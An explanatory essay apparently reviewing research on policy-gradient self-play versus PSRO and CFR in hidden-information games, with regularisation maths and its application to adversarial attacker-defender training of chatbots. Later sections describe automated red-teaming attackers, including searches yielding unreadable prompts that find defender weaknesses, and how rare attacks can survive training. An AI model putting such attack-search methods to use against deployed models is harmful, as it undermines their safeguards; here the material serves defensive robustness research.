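Policy-gradient methods make actions more probable when they earn more reward than expected. In self-play, both players can improve this way in small steps, without training a full best response. Researchers long distrusted this approach in games with hidden information because the players' strategies can cycle instead of settling into an equilibrium. They therefore based learning methods on fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which adjusts the choice at each decision point according to past regrets.

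Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) tested this belief in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They used a version of Liar's Dice and four small-board versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. Each game has 6 million to 27 million distinct situations that a player can face, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. They still managed to write a program that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes.

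They compared seven algorithms. Three were standard policy-gradient methods, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. For each algorithm and game, they ran 50 settings three times each and then the best five settings ten more times, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. None of the algorithms based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR outperformed the policy-gradient methods. PSRO did poorly in most games, although it found exact equilibria in some runs of one Hex variant.

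The table shows PPO's average payoff in direct matches, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. "Abrupt" means that a player who tries an occupied cell loses a turn.

| Game | Against neural fictitious self-play | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.10 | 0.28 |

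Imperfect replies may explain much of the gap. Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play with exact best responses, and after 512 rounds its exploitability, on the halved scale, was 0.10 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.19 in abrupt Dark Hex. That is roughly level with one of the policy-gradient methods, which reached about 0.14 and 0.20, as estimated with learned opponents. Fictitious play was still slow, since one version of CFR reached about 0.001 or less in the same number of rounds.

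As the paper states, the comparison is limited because four of the five games are similar and the researchers tested only the original version of PSRO. Anytime PSRO, self-play PSRO and Global PSRO might have done better. Zhang and colleagues did not compare Global PSRO with policy-gradient self-play, so it is unclear which is stronger.

A newer policy-gradient method, from Fan and Farina's (2026) *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, reduced exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned methods of the same kind. Equilibrium players choose many actions at random, which adds noise to the estimated value of earlier actions. The method averages over the possible later actions instead of relying on the one that was drawn.

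### Why regularisation stops the cycling

Regularisation here means a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. Magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method that Samuel Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, shows the effect most clearly. In each round, a player with current strategy πₜ chooses the new strategy π that maximizes

average payoff − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The second term pulls the player towards the reference strategy ρ with strength α, and the third keeps each step small, with step size η.

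In matching pennies, the row player wins 1 if two coins match and the column player wins 1 if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. Let a and b be the row and column players' log odds of choosing heads. Both are 0 at equilibrium, and ρ is an even mixture.

1. The row player gains from heads when the column player leans towards heads, so a increases by about ηb.
2. The column player wants to differ, so b decreases by about ηa.
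3. Without regularisation, these changes turn the pair (a, b) around the equilibrium. Each player responds to where the opponent was a moment ago, so every step also overshoots slightly. The squared distance a² + b² grows by a factor of 1 + η² per round.
4. The pull towards ρ divides both a and b by 1 + αη. The squared distance now changes by a factor of (1 + η²)/(1 + αη)².
5. If α is more than about half of η, this factor is below 1, and the players spiral inward.

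With η = 0.1 and no regularisation, two players who start close to equilibrium are about 64% farther away after 100 rounds. With regularisation at α = 0.1, they are about 39% closer, so the latest strategies are usable on their own, whereas fictitious play and double oracle produce a mixture of many policies. For a chatbot, such a mixture would mean keeping many models available.

In matching pennies, the reference strategy is also the equilibrium. In games where the two differ, the pull toward the reference strategy shifts the result away from equilibrium. Once the players' strategies have stopped changing, a player can still gain up to α ln(1/ρ(y)) by switching to an option y, where ρ(y) is the probability of y under the reference strategy. Training can reduce this error by lowering α over time or by moving the reference strategy.

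Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, prove that a policy-gradient method can approach the regularised equilibrium in self-play. Their guarantee applies to the best strategy produced during training, which may not be the last one, so a user needs some way to identify the best one.

### What carries over to language models

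One advantage of policy-gradient self-play for language models is that it needs no payoff table. At 100 dialogues per pair, PSRO's table for 20 attackers and 20 defenders would take 40,000 dialogues. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that playing games to fill the table took most of PSRO's running time. Anytime PSRO and self-play PSRO also avoid the table, because they estimate payoffs from the training games.

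Another option is to predict some payoffs instead of measuring them, as *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) does. At first, its method had higher exploitability than uniform sampling (0.262 compared with 0.208) because it had almost no data to predict from. Wrong predictions also change which opponents the oracle trains against, and therefore which strategies it finds.

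The size of the strategy space is a harder problem. An even mixture is a poor reference strategy for text, because almost all of the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens are gibberish. With α = 0.01, the formula above limits each player's gain to 10.8, which is uninformative if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, because no gain could then exceed 2. Lowering the limit to 0.05 would require an α of about 0.00005. In matching pennies, the step size would then have to be below about 0.0001 to prevent cycling.

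Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller version of this problem in *EMAgnet*. Players of rock-paper-scissors had to walk across a grid to reach each option, and most sequences of steps reached none of them and lost. With a uniform reference strategy, the players spent early training on these useless walks. By the time the pull toward the reference was weak enough to avoid them, it was too weak to keep the players mixing their choices. *EMAgnet* instead uses a moving average of the policy's own parameters as the reference. It converged within 2 million steps of training, while one version of the standard method learned almost nothing for 7 million and another stayed highly exploitable throughout.

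Language-model training usually takes the original model as the reference, which avoids most gibberish but favours attacks that model already tends to write. With α = 0.05, the unused gain from an attack is at most 0.23 if the original model writes it once in 100 attempts, and at most 1.04 if it writes it once in a billion. Even if training works perfectly, the regularised equilibrium may therefore leave a serious weakness in place if the attack that exploits it is rare enough.

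A good reference strategy would give better protection. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) proves that if the reference strategies have exploitability ε and no payoff exceeds R, the regularised equilibrium has exploitability at most ε + R√(4ε/α). With R = α = 1, the bound is 0.21 for ε = 0.01, but 1.91 for ε = 0.5, close to the maximum of 2. Nobody knows ε for an ordinary chat model, and there is little reason to expect it to be small.

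Research on language models supports regularisation, although mostly in different games. In a preference game, two models answer the same request and a judge picks the better answer. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) notes that the latest model may not converge without the KL terms. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) reports convergence to the equilibrium of the original game rather than the regularised one. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), in which one model both sets and solves tasks, describes the KL penalty as pivotal. These results make cycling less of a concern, but they don't show that a red-teaming attacker would find rare attacks.

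Self-play can also fail for reasons that regularisation does not fix. Nie and colleagues prove that scoring the same output in both roles within one group provides no strategic training signal. The output's reward is r in one role and −r in the other, so the two updates cancel exactly. Scoring the roles in separate groups, as Self-RedTeam does, avoids this. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a model's outputs still became less varied during self-play, and faster when both roles were learning.

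The biggest obstacle to applying Rudolph and colleagues' result is measuring exploitability. They used exact exploitability to choose the best of 50 settings for each algorithm and game. A developer training chatbots has to choose settings with an imperfect attacker, and may pick the ones whose weaknesses that attacker misses. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting video game, faces the same difficulty. It trains a fresh opponent against each finished policy because exact exploitability is infeasible to compute.

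### Practical safeguards

A user can make any of these algorithms more reliable by querying several oracles and keeping the best reply they find. The combined error against each opponent mixture is then the smallest of the individual errors. For example, suppose one oracle falls short by 0.3 against half of the mixtures, a second falls short by 0.3 against the other half, and each is perfect otherwise. Together they are perfect against every mixture, but the second oracle would add nothing if both missed the same reply.

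The oracles should therefore differ in more than their random start. Two chat models may not differ enough, since Jiang and colleagues found that different models give similar replies. For red-teaming, a more varied set might include a prompted model, a model fine-tuned to attack, and an automated search that can produce unreadable prompts. This kind of search found far more weaknesses in AdvGame's defender than AdvGame's own attacker did.

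Human-written strategies help when all the oracles miss the same strategies. In the earlier example, where the oracle never returned paper, adding paper by hand was enough to reach the true equilibrium. Double oracle's guarantee holds for any starting lists, so extra strategies can't invalidate it. However, they increase the number of payoffs to estimate and can make an intermediate mixture worse, as in Waugh and colleagues' example. The user should search for new attacks again after adding strategies.

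It also helps to keep old opponents, because an agent trained by self-play can forget how to beat them. Training equally against all of them wastes many games on weak ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses opponents according to how often the agent beats them. Suppose the agent beats each of two old opponents 90% of the time and a third 20% of the time. If each opponent is weighted by the agent's loss rate against it, the third appears in 80% of the training games.

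Finally, a failed search should trigger a larger one before the algorithm stops. Suppose an attacker makes 300 attempts in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in total, and finds no improvement in the last round. If one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, those last 300 attempts had a 74% chance of all failing. Another 3,000 attempts would reduce the chance of a miss to below 5% and add a third to the total so far. Making 3,000 attempts in every round would have required 90,000. If the larger search finds an improvement that holds up on fresh matches, the algorithm adds it and continues, then runs another large search the next time a regular search fails.
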